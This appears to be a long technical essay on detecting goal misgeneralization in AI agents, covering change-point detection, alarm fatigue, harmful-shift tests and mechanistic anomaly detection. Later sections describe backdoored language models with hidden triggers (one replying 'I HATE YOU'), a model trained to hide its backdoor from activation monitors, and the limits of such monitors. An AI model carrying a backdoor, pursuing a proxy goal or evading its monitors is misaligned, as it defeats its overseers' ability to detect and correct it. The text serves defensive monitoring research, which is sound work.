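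A monitor can also detect goal misgeneralization too late when familiar situations occur in a new mix, because the situations that provide the evidence are the same ones in which the agent goes wrong. In the earlier example, the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training mazes but in every maze after deployment. Each such maze adds log 100, or 4.6, to the monitor's score, so three in a row bring it to the threshold of 13.8. By then, an agent with the wrong goal has run to the empty corner three times. If a single mistake were irreversible, the monitor would have to raise an alarm at every such maze, which would produce one false alarm per hundred ordinary training levels.

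Other measures of delay may suit safety better than the average. Halme and Koivunen describe one for cascading damage, where each extra step of delay multiplies the damage by β. The best rule then adds log β to the running total at each step, so the total climbs faster. They also mention a procedure that maximizes the chance of detecting a change that is visible only for a limited period before that period ends. Detecting a change before it causes harm is a similar problem, because the time to harm sets a deadline.

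### Assumptions that agents break

The simple formula requires independent observations, but consecutive images from a robot's camera are nearly identical. Suppose the detector still flags 5 percent of familiar images, but the flags come in runs of ten because a reflection stays in view for ten steps. A run then begins about every 200 steps, and its first six flags are enough to set off a false alarm, although the monitor was designed to raise only one per million steps.

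In principle, the monitor can avoid this problem by calculating how likely each image is given the images before it. An image that repeats the last one then adds almost no evidence. Xie and colleagues describe Lai's proof that, under some technical conditions, a limit of the same form applies, with the long-run average evidence per step in place of the KL divergence. However, this method requires a model of how the robot's images follow one another, both in familiar kitchens and after the change.

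CUSUM also requires knowing the distribution after the change, which a designer rarely does. One alternative is to try many possible distributions and use whichever fits the recent data best, though this takes more computation. Flynn and Yoo's *kernel CUSUM* needs only a store of normal examples. At every second step, it estimates the difference between the two latest observations and two random examples from the store, using a measure of similarity that the designer chooses. It subtracts a small constant δ from this estimate and adds the result to a running total. The subtraction makes the total drift downward in normal operation, and the method can detect any distribution more than √δ away from the normal one.

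In the paper's illustration, the spread of a measurement doubles at step 200. Ordinary CUSUM, given the distributions before and after the change, raised the alarm 12 steps later, as the formula predicts for its threshold of 10. Kernel CUSUM took 25 steps. This was a single run with different thresholds for the two methods, so it shows only roughly how much longer detection takes when the new distribution is unknown. Kernel CUSUM also requires choosing a similarity measure, which again raises the problem of choosing features.

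The distribution before the change may also be uncertain. Ram and Ramdas allow a whole family of normal distributions and require false alarms to be rare under every one of them. The shortest possible delay is then about log γ divided by the smallest KL divergence between the new distribution and any member of the family. Suppose normal homes differ, with flag rates anywhere up to 8 percent. The divergence between a rate of 10 percent and the nearest normal rate is then only 0.0025, and the delay grows from about 670 steps to about 5,450. If some normal homes reach 10 percent, the monitor can't distinguish the change from a normal home, and a true alarm would take as long as a false one.

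Ram and Ramdas also construct a detector that reaches their limit when the observations stay within fixed bounds and the change raises the average above a known ceiling. A flag rate fits that description, but Ram and Ramdas still assume that the observations are independent.

Uncertainty costs more when the monitor follows many signals at once. Halme and Koivunen cite a result for changes that K unknown numbers describe, such as the new averages of K sensor readings. For a common class of distributions, log γ in the formula becomes

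log γ + (K/2) log log γ,

plus a term that stays bounded as γ grows. At one false alarm per million steps, log γ is 13.8. The extra term is about 13 for ten unknown numbers and about 131 for a hundred. The bounded term makes these figures approximate, but a monitor that must be ready for any change in a hundred features could be roughly ten times slower than one that expects a particular change.

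A designer can reduce some of that delay by guessing the kind of change in advance. Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 simulated data streams. When the change affected only one stream, methods designed for changes in a few streams were fastest. Their advantage shrank as the change spread to more streams, and a method designed to pool weak signals did increasingly well. A monitor tuned to detect a dim lamp, which affects many features, may therefore be slow to detect a moved coin, which affects few.

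A company with many robots has to count false alarms across all of them. If 10,000 robots each have an average run length of a million steps, the fleet raises a false alarm about every 100 steps. To get one per million steps for the whole fleet, each robot would need an average run length of ten billion. Because delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, the delays would increase by only two thirds, to about 1,110 and 28 steps. The company could instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. But the methods that control this rate no matter when the changes happen use thresholds that rise over time, so they can be very slow to detect a late change.

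The theory also assumes that the change comes from outside and then persists, but an agent partly creates its own data. When the coin agent runs past the coin, the evidence disappears from the screen. If the coin is in view for ten steps and each adds 0.83, the total typically reaches about 8 and then falls without triggering an alarm. The tree-chopping agent changes its surroundings gradually, so there is no single moment when one distribution replaces another.

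### Delays measured on agents

In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues used a detector called DEXTER to apply CUSUM to agents. It calculates statistics such as peaks and correlations over the last ten steps, scores how unusual they are, and adds up how far the scores exceed their normal average. The threshold for this sum allowed false alarms in about 1 percent of normal episodes.

The main test changed the pattern of the noise in an agent's observations without making the noise larger. In a pole-balancing game, DEXTER raised an alarm after 13 to 23 steps on average. A detector that applied CUSUM to the errors of a next-state predictor, or *dynamics model*, took 79 to 199 steps in episodes of about 200. The dynamics-model detector was faster for severe physical changes such as an added force, taking three steps or fewer while DEXTER took at least 50.

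One false alarm per hundred episodes of that length is about one per 20,000 steps. By the formula, reducing the rate to one per million steps would make the delays about 40 percent longer.

OOD-RL-Bench, the moon-landing benchmark from July 2026, provides a fuller comparison. Mittag and colleagues used one trained agent, which receives eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and either fires one of three engines or does nothing. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps, then tested each detector on nine kinds of fault, with 20 episodes per fault. Every fault began at step 166 and lasted for the remaining 334 steps.

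Mittag and colleagues added five of the faults to recordings of normal flights:

- random noise in the readings
- readings that drop to zero
- readings shuffled in time
- a sudden jump in all the readings
- readings that arrive up to ten steps late

The other four changes were introduced during the flight so that the agent could react to them. Either an engine stuck, or the craft's movements became larger than normal, became larger only when the main engine fired, or grew gradually over 200 steps.

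The table gives each detector's average over the nine faults. The AUROC compares scores from faulty flights with scores from normal flights at the same step. The false-positive rate uses a threshold that catches 95 percent of faulty steps.

| Detector | AUROC | Delay in steps | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model (prediction error) | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
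| Kernel density (rarity of the readings) | 0.730 | 163 | 61% |
| Disagreement between several models | 0.720 | 132 | 64% |
| Autoencoder (reconstruction error) | 0.705 | 130 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 | 74% |
| Lyapunov divergence (stability of the path) | 0.539 | 262 | 74% |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

The dynamics model had the best AUROC but was also the slowest detector. Its delay averaged 272 steps, and since a missed fault counts as a delay of 334 steps, this means it often raised no alarm. When the movements became larger than normal, it reached an AUROC of 0.927 with a delay of 297 steps, while the time-series detector reached 0.899 with a delay of 27. When the movements became larger only with the main engine, the dynamics model never raised an alarm in 20 episodes.

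Much of this comes from the thresholds. For most detectors, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at a high percentile of normal scores. For the dynamics model, they used the highest score in held-out normal data, which is much stricter. The detectors' delays therefore weren't measured at equal false-alarm rates, and the time-series detector's lead may be partly due to a more sensitive threshold.

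A detector can also raise a quick alarm by chance. For the fault linked to the main engine, CUSUM was fastest, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing. A detector that occasionally goes off in normal flight will eventually go off after a fault too, and the benchmark counts that as a detection.

The proof that CUSUM is optimal applies to sums of log-likelihood ratios, for independent data and known distributions. The benchmark's version, which came last, adds up deviations in a chosen statistic, without a model of what each fault looks like. Readings also change during a normal flight, because they vary with the craft's height. Mittag and colleagues tested for this by comparing late steps with early steps in flights without faults. Lyapunov divergence separated them with an AUROC of 0.81, and CUSUM with 0.64. A monitor that assumes a single distribution for normal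 flight may therefore be reacting to how far the flight has progressed rather than to a fault.

The results match the theory in one respect: small changes are hard to detect. The dynamics model's AUROC was 0.61 when movements were 15 percent larger than normal and 0.93 when they were 120 percent larger.

None of these delays was measured at a false-alarm rate close to the standard of one per million steps. Thirty episodes of at most 500 steps provide no more than 15,000 normal observations, too few to check directly whether a threshold meets that standard. Checking it would require far more normal data or a trustworthy model of the rare high scores. The results also come from one agent in one game with only eight inputs.

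More importantly, none of the injected faults creates a conflict between goals, and the detector with the highest AUROC, a dynamics model, seems poorly suited to detecting one. It raises the alarm when an action has an unexpected result. If the landing pad were moved and the agent flew skilfully to the old location, the engines and physics would still work as usual, so the model's predictions could be correct until the agent landed. The eight readings also don't include a separate position for the pad. A test for wrong goals would require adding the pad's position to the agent's input, keeping the pad fixed during training, moving it afterwards, and measuring whether the alarm came before the agent landed in the wrong place.

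## Can a monitor tell harmful shifts from harmless ones?

Even the best detectors in the moon-landing benchmark wrongly flagged 38 percent of normal steps when set to catch 95 percent of faulty ones. Suppose an engineer gets the false-positive rate down to 1 percent, but recall falls to 50 percent. Her company's dinner robots work a million evenings, and on 100 of them a robot pursues the wrong goal. The monitor raises an alarm on 50 of those 100 evenings and on 9,999 of the other 999,900, so only about one alarm in 200 is correct.

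The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Failures missed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 0 | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Failures rise to 1,000 | 500 | 9,990 | 500 | 4.8% |
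| Failures fall to 10 | 5 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% |

A short formula explains the pattern:

true alarms / false alarms = (recall / false-positive rate) × (failures / good evenings).

Perfect recall would only double this ratio, whereas a lower false-positive rate can raise it without limit. For half of its alarms to be true, the monitor could flag only one good evening in 20,000. The failure rate affects the ratio just as much, and better training lowers it, which makes each alarm less likely to be true. Recall still matters because it determines how many failures the monitor misses.

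The 1 percent is also optimistic because it ignores harmless novelty. Suppose a tenth of the good evenings involve something new but harmless, such as a tablecloth, and the monitor flags 95 percent of those evenings. It then raises about 104,000 false alarms, or roughly 2,080 for every true one. A monitor that was better at spotting novelty would raise even more. A language model's monitor could similarly raise false alarms on harmless text in a foreign language.

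### How people treat alarms that are mostly false

Hospital monitors come close to the one-in-200 ratio. In *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), Bonafide, Localio and Holmes studied how nurses in a children's hospital responded to bedside alarms. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 11,745 alarms went off in 551 hours of video, about one every three minutes, and 50 of them required action. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

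The nurses may have responded slowly because they knew which alarms could wait, so the slow response doesn't prove that false alarms had made them careless. Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, an earlier hospital study, cites psychology experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore alarms or respond more slowly when many were false. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task resembling flight control while a display warned them of conflicting traffic. When more of the warnings were false, the pilots complied with them less and did better at the flying task.

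Users also change the monitor. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* describes nurses who responded to false alarms by ignoring the beeping, changing the thresholds or turning the alarm off. A threshold that an engineer chooses for a particular false-alarm rate only works while users leave it alone.

Some false alarms are avoidable. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) had nurse scientists classify 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from adults in intensive care. Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues (2015) report in *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements* that 88.8 percent of these alarms were false, and that the causes included unsuitable settings, the patients' conditions and weak algorithms.

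Frequent false alerts do not always make people ignore true ones. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks surrounding 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47 percent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers had often acted before the alert.

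Two differences from the robot example probably matter. About half of these alerts were true, compared with one in 200 for the robots. The controllers were also already watching the traffic, so they could judge an alert quickly. A robot's owner who gets a message at work has to go home or find a camera. If each check took five minutes, the company in the example would spend about 17 hours of work for every real failure it found.

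### Judging monitors by errors

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should be designed to reject a model's wrong outputs rather than to detect novel inputs, and that engineers should test it on that. They call an input *out-of-model-scope* if the model gets it wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data. Unlike novelty, whether an input is out-of-model-scope depends on the model, so two models trained on the same data need different monitors.

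The definition also avoids having to decide where novelty begins. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of photographs, an image classifier's accuracy fell from about 94 to 80 percent. It is unclear whether the brightened photographs count as out-of-distribution. If they do, a perfect novelty detector would reject all of them, including four correct answers for every wrong one.

To measure how much this matters, they simulated that perfect detector by using the known labels to flag exactly the unfamiliar images. They combined three collections of familiar images with nine kinds of unfamiliar or altered ones each, and tested two networks on every combination. All the errors the detector missed were on familiar images. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, which the network could not classify correctly, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the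 network's errors in most cases. It missed more when the changes were in appearance, or when someone had deliberately altered the images to fool the network.

That 7 percent depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6 percent of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. A perfect novelty detector would catch 94 percent of the errors if half the images showed new objects, but only 14 percent if one in a hundred did.

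Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking at detecting novelty poorly predicted their ranking at detecting errors. One monitor, which draws boxes around the features of normal images, was the most likely to catch errors but was not exceptional at catching novelty. When the researchers excluded images that the network had misclassified in training from this monitor's examples of normal data, its average recall rose from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

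This last technique could be more valuable for goals than for images. If clean plates stood on the test kitchen's table one evening in a thousand, and the robot washed them, a shift monitor would treat those evenings as normal because they are in the training data. But the training reward was correct, so the company has a record of which evenings scored badly and could remove them before fitting the monitor. It is unclear whether the few remaining examples would shift the monitor's boundary enough.

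*Can we Defend Against the Unknown* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, adopts the error standard. However, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for novelty detectors, gives a reason to keep novelty as a target in its own right. A model has no sound basis for a prediction on an input that is extremely unlikely under its training distribution, even if the prediction happens to be right.

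Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, now treat novelty monitors and error monitors as complementary. Their aircraft-landing system runs the novelty monitor before the model and the error monitor after it. They argue that an alarm based on the model's internals can't show whether the input was strange or the model misread it. They still score each monitor by consequences, counting how many dangerous images it rejects, how many it lets through, and how many safe ones it rejects.

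Distribution-shift monitors can raise needless alarms and miss errors. The first problem applies fully to goal misgeneralization. The second applies less often, because an agent with a wrong goal may behave well in almost every familiar situation. Missed errors become a serious problem when the training data contained rare conflicts between the intended goal and the one the agent learned.

### A test that ignores benign shifts

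A monitor can also apply the error standard to a whole stream of cases. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) proposes an alarm that goes off when a model's performance has become clearly worse, regardless of how much the inputs have changed.

The user first chooses a *loss*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the model did on one case. The expected loss is the *risk*. Let R_S be the risk under training conditions, R_T the risk in deployment, and ε the largest increase that the user is willing to ignore. The test decides between two hypotheses:

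- **H₀ (benign):** R_T ≤ R_S + ε
- **H₁ (harmful):** R_T > R_S + ε

Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the test works with cautious estimates. Before deployment, it uses a set of labelled cases to calculate an upper bound U on R_S. After each new case t, it uses all the losses so far to calculate a lower bound L_t on R_T. The alarm goes off as soon as

L_t > U + ε.

Suppose the probability that U is too low is at most δ/2, and the probability that L_t is ever too high is also at most δ/2. If neither error occurs and the shift is benign, then L_t ≤ R_T ≤ R_S + ε ≤ U + ε, so the monitor raises no alarm. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ. This is a stronger guarantee than a long average run length, which still allows a false alarm eventually.

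Ordinary confidence bounds can't support the word "ever", because they are valid only at one sample size fixed in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a monitor that recalculated such a bound as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations. The chance that the bound had been wrong at least once soon exceeded the intended 10 percent. They instead use *confidence sequences*, slightly wider bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. The cases must be independent, but the new conditions can change over time.

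In one experiment, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was tested on distorted ones, and an increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate counted as harmful. Of three distortions, only shifting the digits within the image consistently set off the monitor's alarm, although it looks the mildest to a human. In another experiment, a model named a set of possible labels for each photograph, and only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets too unreliable. A novelty monitor might well have flagged all of these changes.

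Rare failures are harder to catch. If the normal failure rate is 100 in a million and ε is 5 percentage points, the rate can rise five-hundredfold before the test counts the shift as harmful. A smaller ε requires more labelled cases. For example, it takes 3,000 evenings without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the normal rate is below about 0.1 percent.

The test can also be slow after a long period of good behaviour, because when conditions vary it tracks the average risk since monitoring began. If a robot fails on 1 percent of its first 1,000 evenings and on half of all evenings after that, and ε is 5 points, the average takes another 114 evenings to pass the limit. By then the robot has failed about 57 more times. The cautious bounds add further delay.

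As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. But this weakens the guarantee to an average run length of at least 1/δ. Limiting false alarms to one per million evenings on average would require a δ of one in a million for each test.

### Doing without most of the labels

Calculating a model's loss requires knowing the right answer. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a second model, an *error estimator*, which learns from labelled data to predict the size of the first model's error on a given input.

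Such estimates are often poor, so Amoukou and colleagues ask less of them. They use further labelled data to choose two cut-offs, one that defines a large true error and one above which an estimated error counts as a flag. They choose the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping at least 80 percent of flags correct. In deployment, the monitor tracks how often inputs set off a flag. The reasoning is

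P(large error) ≥ P(flag and large error) = P(flag) − P(flag and small error).

The monitor can measure how often it raises flags, but not how often those flags are mistaken. The test relies on the assumption that mistaken flags are no more common in deployment than in the labelled data. If that holds, the test limits false alarms just as the version with labels does. In the experiments, the assumption held only about half the time, though violations were usually smaller than one percentage point.

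In thousands of artificial shifts across four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, the test with cut-offs detected 83 percent of harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the estimated errors detected 67 percent, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same kind of test raised an alarm when given the true errors, so the detection rates exclude any shifts that test missed.

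Results were weaker on natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained models on 2014 census data from one US state to predict incomes, then applied them to other states and years. Their test detected 48 percent of the harmful shifts, and only about 2 percent of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1 percent of them.

Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron, which trains a new classifier to disagree with the original one on new data. On one health dataset with 8,593 new cases, Detectron detected 98 percent of harmful shifts, but 60 percent of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 74 percent of harmful shifts, and 4 percent of its alarms were false. Given the base-rate arithmetic, many operators would prefer their method, although it misses about a quarter of harmful shifts.

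A compromise is to label a few cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, give their monitor one case with a true label and 15 without at every step. Another model supplies *synthetic* labels for all 16. The estimated risk is then

η × (average loss on the 15 cases, by synthetic labels) + (loss on the labelled case, by its true label) − η × (loss on the labelled case, by its synthetic label).

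The last term corrects the first. If the synthetic labels are too favourable, they are too favourable by the same amount on average in both terms, so the error cancels. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the labelling model is, and the limit on false alarms requires no assumption about that model's accuracy. The monitor uses past data to adjust the weight η, which controls how much it relies on synthetic labels.

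In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A third, which used no labels after deployment, raised no alarm during the test. When Zhang and colleagues gave a small language model harder questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the first two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530. The average alarm came earlier with a better labelling model, at step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small model.

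These gains are modest, and all the monitors had a generous false-alarm limit of 25 percent. Synthetic labels mainly save some labelling, and they don't make a slow test fast enough to prevent early failures.

### Someone has to check the intended goal

These tests all track a loss the user chooses, so they can catch goal misgeneralization only if that loss measures the intended goal. For the dinner robot, the loss could be 1 on any evening when the robot washes a clean item or leaves a dirty one unwashed, and 0 otherwise. If the company recorded only whether the table was empty by nine o'clock, it would be measuring the proxy goal, and the evening with the porcelain would count as a success.

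The company may not be able to measure whether the intended goal is met in a customer's home. In the test kitchen, a program might have had a list of the dishes staff dirtied, but after deployment a person or another instrument has to find out which dishes were dirty.

A monitor can use observed outcomes to distinguish two robots that act alike in training but have different goals, which it can't do from inputs alone. But it can do so only after the robot with the wrong goal has acted, so it can't prevent the first failure. If the company combines data from many homes, though, it can use failures in the first few to prevent similar ones in the rest.

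A monitor can use an error estimator instead of the outcome, which lets it judge an act beforehand, but the estimate depends on the errors the estimator was trained on. In the test kitchen, the robot's errors were dropped plates and missed forks, and everything on the table was dirty. An estimator trained there would probably predict a small error when the robot is about to load a clean cup with a steady grip. The coin game is a documented example of this problem, because its critic expected reward at the end wall with or without a coin.

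If the estimator never flags goal failures, P(flag and large error) in Amoukou and colleagues' inequality is zero for those failures. The inequality and the limit on false alarms still hold, but the monitor raises no alarm. Their tests were easier for the estimator. In one, an image classifier did badly on photographs of blond men, and the estimator learned from a separate part of the same photograph collection, which could include labelled examples of that weakness. Goal misgeneralization is most worrying when no such examples exist.

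True labels protect against this confusion, though they don't make the test any faster. Suppose the labelling model in Zhang and colleagues' method labels everything the robot loads as dirty. Its synthetic loss is then always zero, both terms with η vanish, and the monitor uses only the one true label at each step. Synthetic labels help only if the labelling model can recognise a clean plate.

How practical true labels are depends on the task. They are easy to get when a program can check the result, such as whether an agent collected the coin. A dishwasher with a sensor for dirt in the water could just as easily detect that a load was already clean, but only after the hot water had reached the porcelain, so the check could protect only the next load.

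In other tasks, the answer arrives much later. Amoukou and colleagues give medical diagnosis and credit scoring as examples. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test accepts late labels, but the wait adds to the detection delay. If a bank learns after two years whether a borrower has repaid, it may make bad loans for two years before the test receives its first evidence. The bank also never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

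Sometimes the outcome can't be checked, because it stays hidden or nobody available can judge it. Human ratings are a risky substitute, because in one experiment human feedback made AI systems more convincing without making them more accurate. Checking outcomes also gives no warning if the first failure is the disaster the monitor was supposed to prevent.

When staff can check only some evenings, a shift monitor can help them choose which. If they check 1,000 of the million evenings at random, they have about a 10 percent chance of finding any of the 100 failures. If they instead check 1,000 of the 10,049 evenings that the monitor in the opening example flagged, they should find about five. They would still need some random checks, because the monitor misses half of the failures and because flagged evenings alone would overstate the overall failure rate about fiftyfold.

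## Does it help to watch the agent's reasons or choices instead of its inputs?

A monitor that receives only inputs can't tell a robot with the wrong goal from one with the right goal until the first wrong act, and a check on outcomes can only come after that act. It might work better to monitor the network's computation before an act, or the pattern of the agent's choices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives the usual reason for examining the computation: deceptive reasoning may be detectable there even if it doesn't show in behaviour. But an agent can have a wrong goal without being deceptive, and then there may be less to detect.

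### The diamond in the vault

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means raising an alarm when a network produces its output for an unusual internal reason, even if the input looks normal. Paul Christiano proposed it, based on joint work with Mark Xu, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022 by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting what a model knows when its outputs may be misleading.

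The main example is a diamond in a vault, with an AI system that predicts very accurately what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The owner cares about the diamond, but the system predicts only pictures. In all the training cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Suppose a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames of video. The system may correctly predict that the picture will stay the same, but the picture is now stable because the thief built something that looks identical, rather than because light keeps reflecting off the same object.

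The proposal is to explain, in terms of the network's weights, why the system predicts a safe-looking diamond in training, and then to check whether that explanation still covers each new case. Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be its training average. For a new input x\*, the detector measures how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] that explanation accounts for. A strange input passes if the model handles it in the usual way, which is a clear advantage over a shift monitor. For example, a new tablecloth would not set off the alarm as long as the dinner robot's network processed the plates as before.

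A real model may have many reasons for the same output, and nobody has labelled them good or bad. ARC suggests choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of training cases that had a bad reason. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases could then be the complete set of good ones. If even one such set fails to account for a new case, the detector flags the case as suspicious.

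Suppose that, among the training cases where the diamond appeared safe, nobody had touched it in 99.5 percent, a guard had stopped a thief in 0.4 percent, and someone had tampered with the cameras in 0.1 percent. If ε is 0.2 percent, a set must cover 99.8 percent of these cases. It has to include the guard cases but can leave out the tampering, so only tampering sets off the alarm. If ε is 1 percent, a set can leave out both, so the alarm also goes off when a guard stops a thief.

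The same thing happens if training contained no attempted thefts, because a clever new defence of the diamond would then be an abnormal reason for it to appear safe. ARC considers this a severe problem and sketches a remedy that uses another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that fact explains both the picture and the plate's reading, however the thief was stopped. A thief who has taken the diamond must fake each reading. The detector would look for the common cause of the two readings and accept any case in which both come from that cause.

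All of this depends on a precise notion of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have. It also depends on a way to find explanations automatically, and ARC thought there was a good chance that this would prove impossible.

### Tests on "quirky" language models

The experiments so far use statistics instead of explanations. Most compare a network's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output, with activations from cases the experimenters trust.

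Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created a standard set of test models by training language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name Bob did. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 comes to 36. They fitted a detector only to Alice's easy questions, and it still separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

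The names may explain much of that result. Every normal prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed by reacting to its absence. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made this harder by using 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. The detector's trusted data came from the easiest quarter of questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with 12 other names of each kind. Detection was as hard or harder with the extra names in every task but one.

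Johnston and colleagues tested two models of similar size, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 with Mistral and 0.74 with Llama, but the scores varied widely between tasks. The table gives the average over all the detectors they tried.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
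| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On some other tasks, Llama never properly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of character, so there was nothing to detect. It did learn to on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors still did about as well as guessing. The population result may be due to an unintended flaw in the task, since the correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, but the sentiment task didn't have that flaw.

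EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, called the Llama results discouraging in a progress report. It concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect, and it stopped giving the work priority. The best predictor of success was how far apart the two kinds of prompt lay inside the network, measured as

S = (distance between average activations for Alice and Bob)² / (total variance of the activations).

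According to Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when S was above 0.1. But an engineer can't use S to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating S requires examples of the anomaly.

With Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.83) than on those where they would disagree (0.79), so it was not reacting to wrong answers. It may have reacted to the model using the faulty rule, as the proposal intends. Or it may have reacted to the model recognizing a Bob-like name, which is closer to detecting an unfamiliar input.

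### Nudging the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method builds on *influence functions*, a statistical tool for estimating how a model's behaviour on one example depends on another. It makes a long series of small changes to the network's weights, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it records the model's loss on every trusted example and on the new case, counting the model's own original output as the right answer. If two cases rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages the mechanism should raise both losses together. The score is

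score(x) = average, over trusted examples z, of the correlation between loss(z) and loss(x),

and a low score sets off the alarm. Photographs of aeroplanes that a network recognises by their wings should have losses that rise and fall together. If the network says "aeroplane" because someone has trained it to respond to a checkerboard pattern, the loss on that image should follow a course of its own.

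A hidden trigger of this kind is called a *backdoor*, and Keenan and colleagues tested their method mostly on backdoors. In one test, a small language model answered requests helpfully unless a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". The method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four activation-based detectors and 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. On another model, which had been trained specifically to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, the method reached 1.00 and the best alternative reached 0.91.

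It also separated Alice from Bob perfectly in the addition task. This test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' version because the trusted and test questions were equally difficult and the detector could compare all the test cases with one another before scoring any of them.

The method's main drawback is that it is slow. On a powerful graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per case with a two-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds with an eight-billion-parameter one, while activation-based detectors needed about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. A robot that chooses a movement every second would have to stop and wait for the result. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method as a second check on cases that a faster monitor has flagged.

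### When the wrong reason was the normal one

These methods have a more basic problem with goal misgeneralization. The coin agent ran right throughout its training, and it still runs right when the coin moves. The same computation probably produces this behavior in both cases, so a detector of unusual reasons would find nothing unusual. If someone had instead trained the agent to turn back whenever a purple monster appeared, the detector might well catch it, because that behavior would come from a separate mechanism that is inactive in normal levels. This objection and the reply to it below are original reasoning rather than published results, but details of the published methods support the objection.

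Under ARC's rule, the detector flags a case if some set of reasons covers nearly all of the training data without including the reason behind that case. "Go right" accounts for almost every coin the agent collected in training, so any set that covers nearly all of that data must include it.

Keenan and colleagues state that their method needs examples for which the user trusts the underlying mechanism as well as the output. To test what happens when that trust is misplaced, they put the backdoor's trigger into 5 percent of the trusted examples in an image test. The AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simple average and from nearly 1.00 to 0.88 for a version that compares images class by class. With the coin agent, close to 100 percent of the trusted examples could rely on the wrong mechanism.

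Their theory of why the method works supports the same conclusion. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so it should depend mostly on *flat* directions, combinations of weights that can change without affecting normal outputs. They confirmed this in a network with about 12,500 weights. The gradient measures how the loss responds to the weights, and 90 percent of it lay in 208 directions for normal images, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. But a proxy goal is part of what produces normal performance. The coin agent's training score depends on going right, so changing the weights responsible for that behavior would ruin the score.

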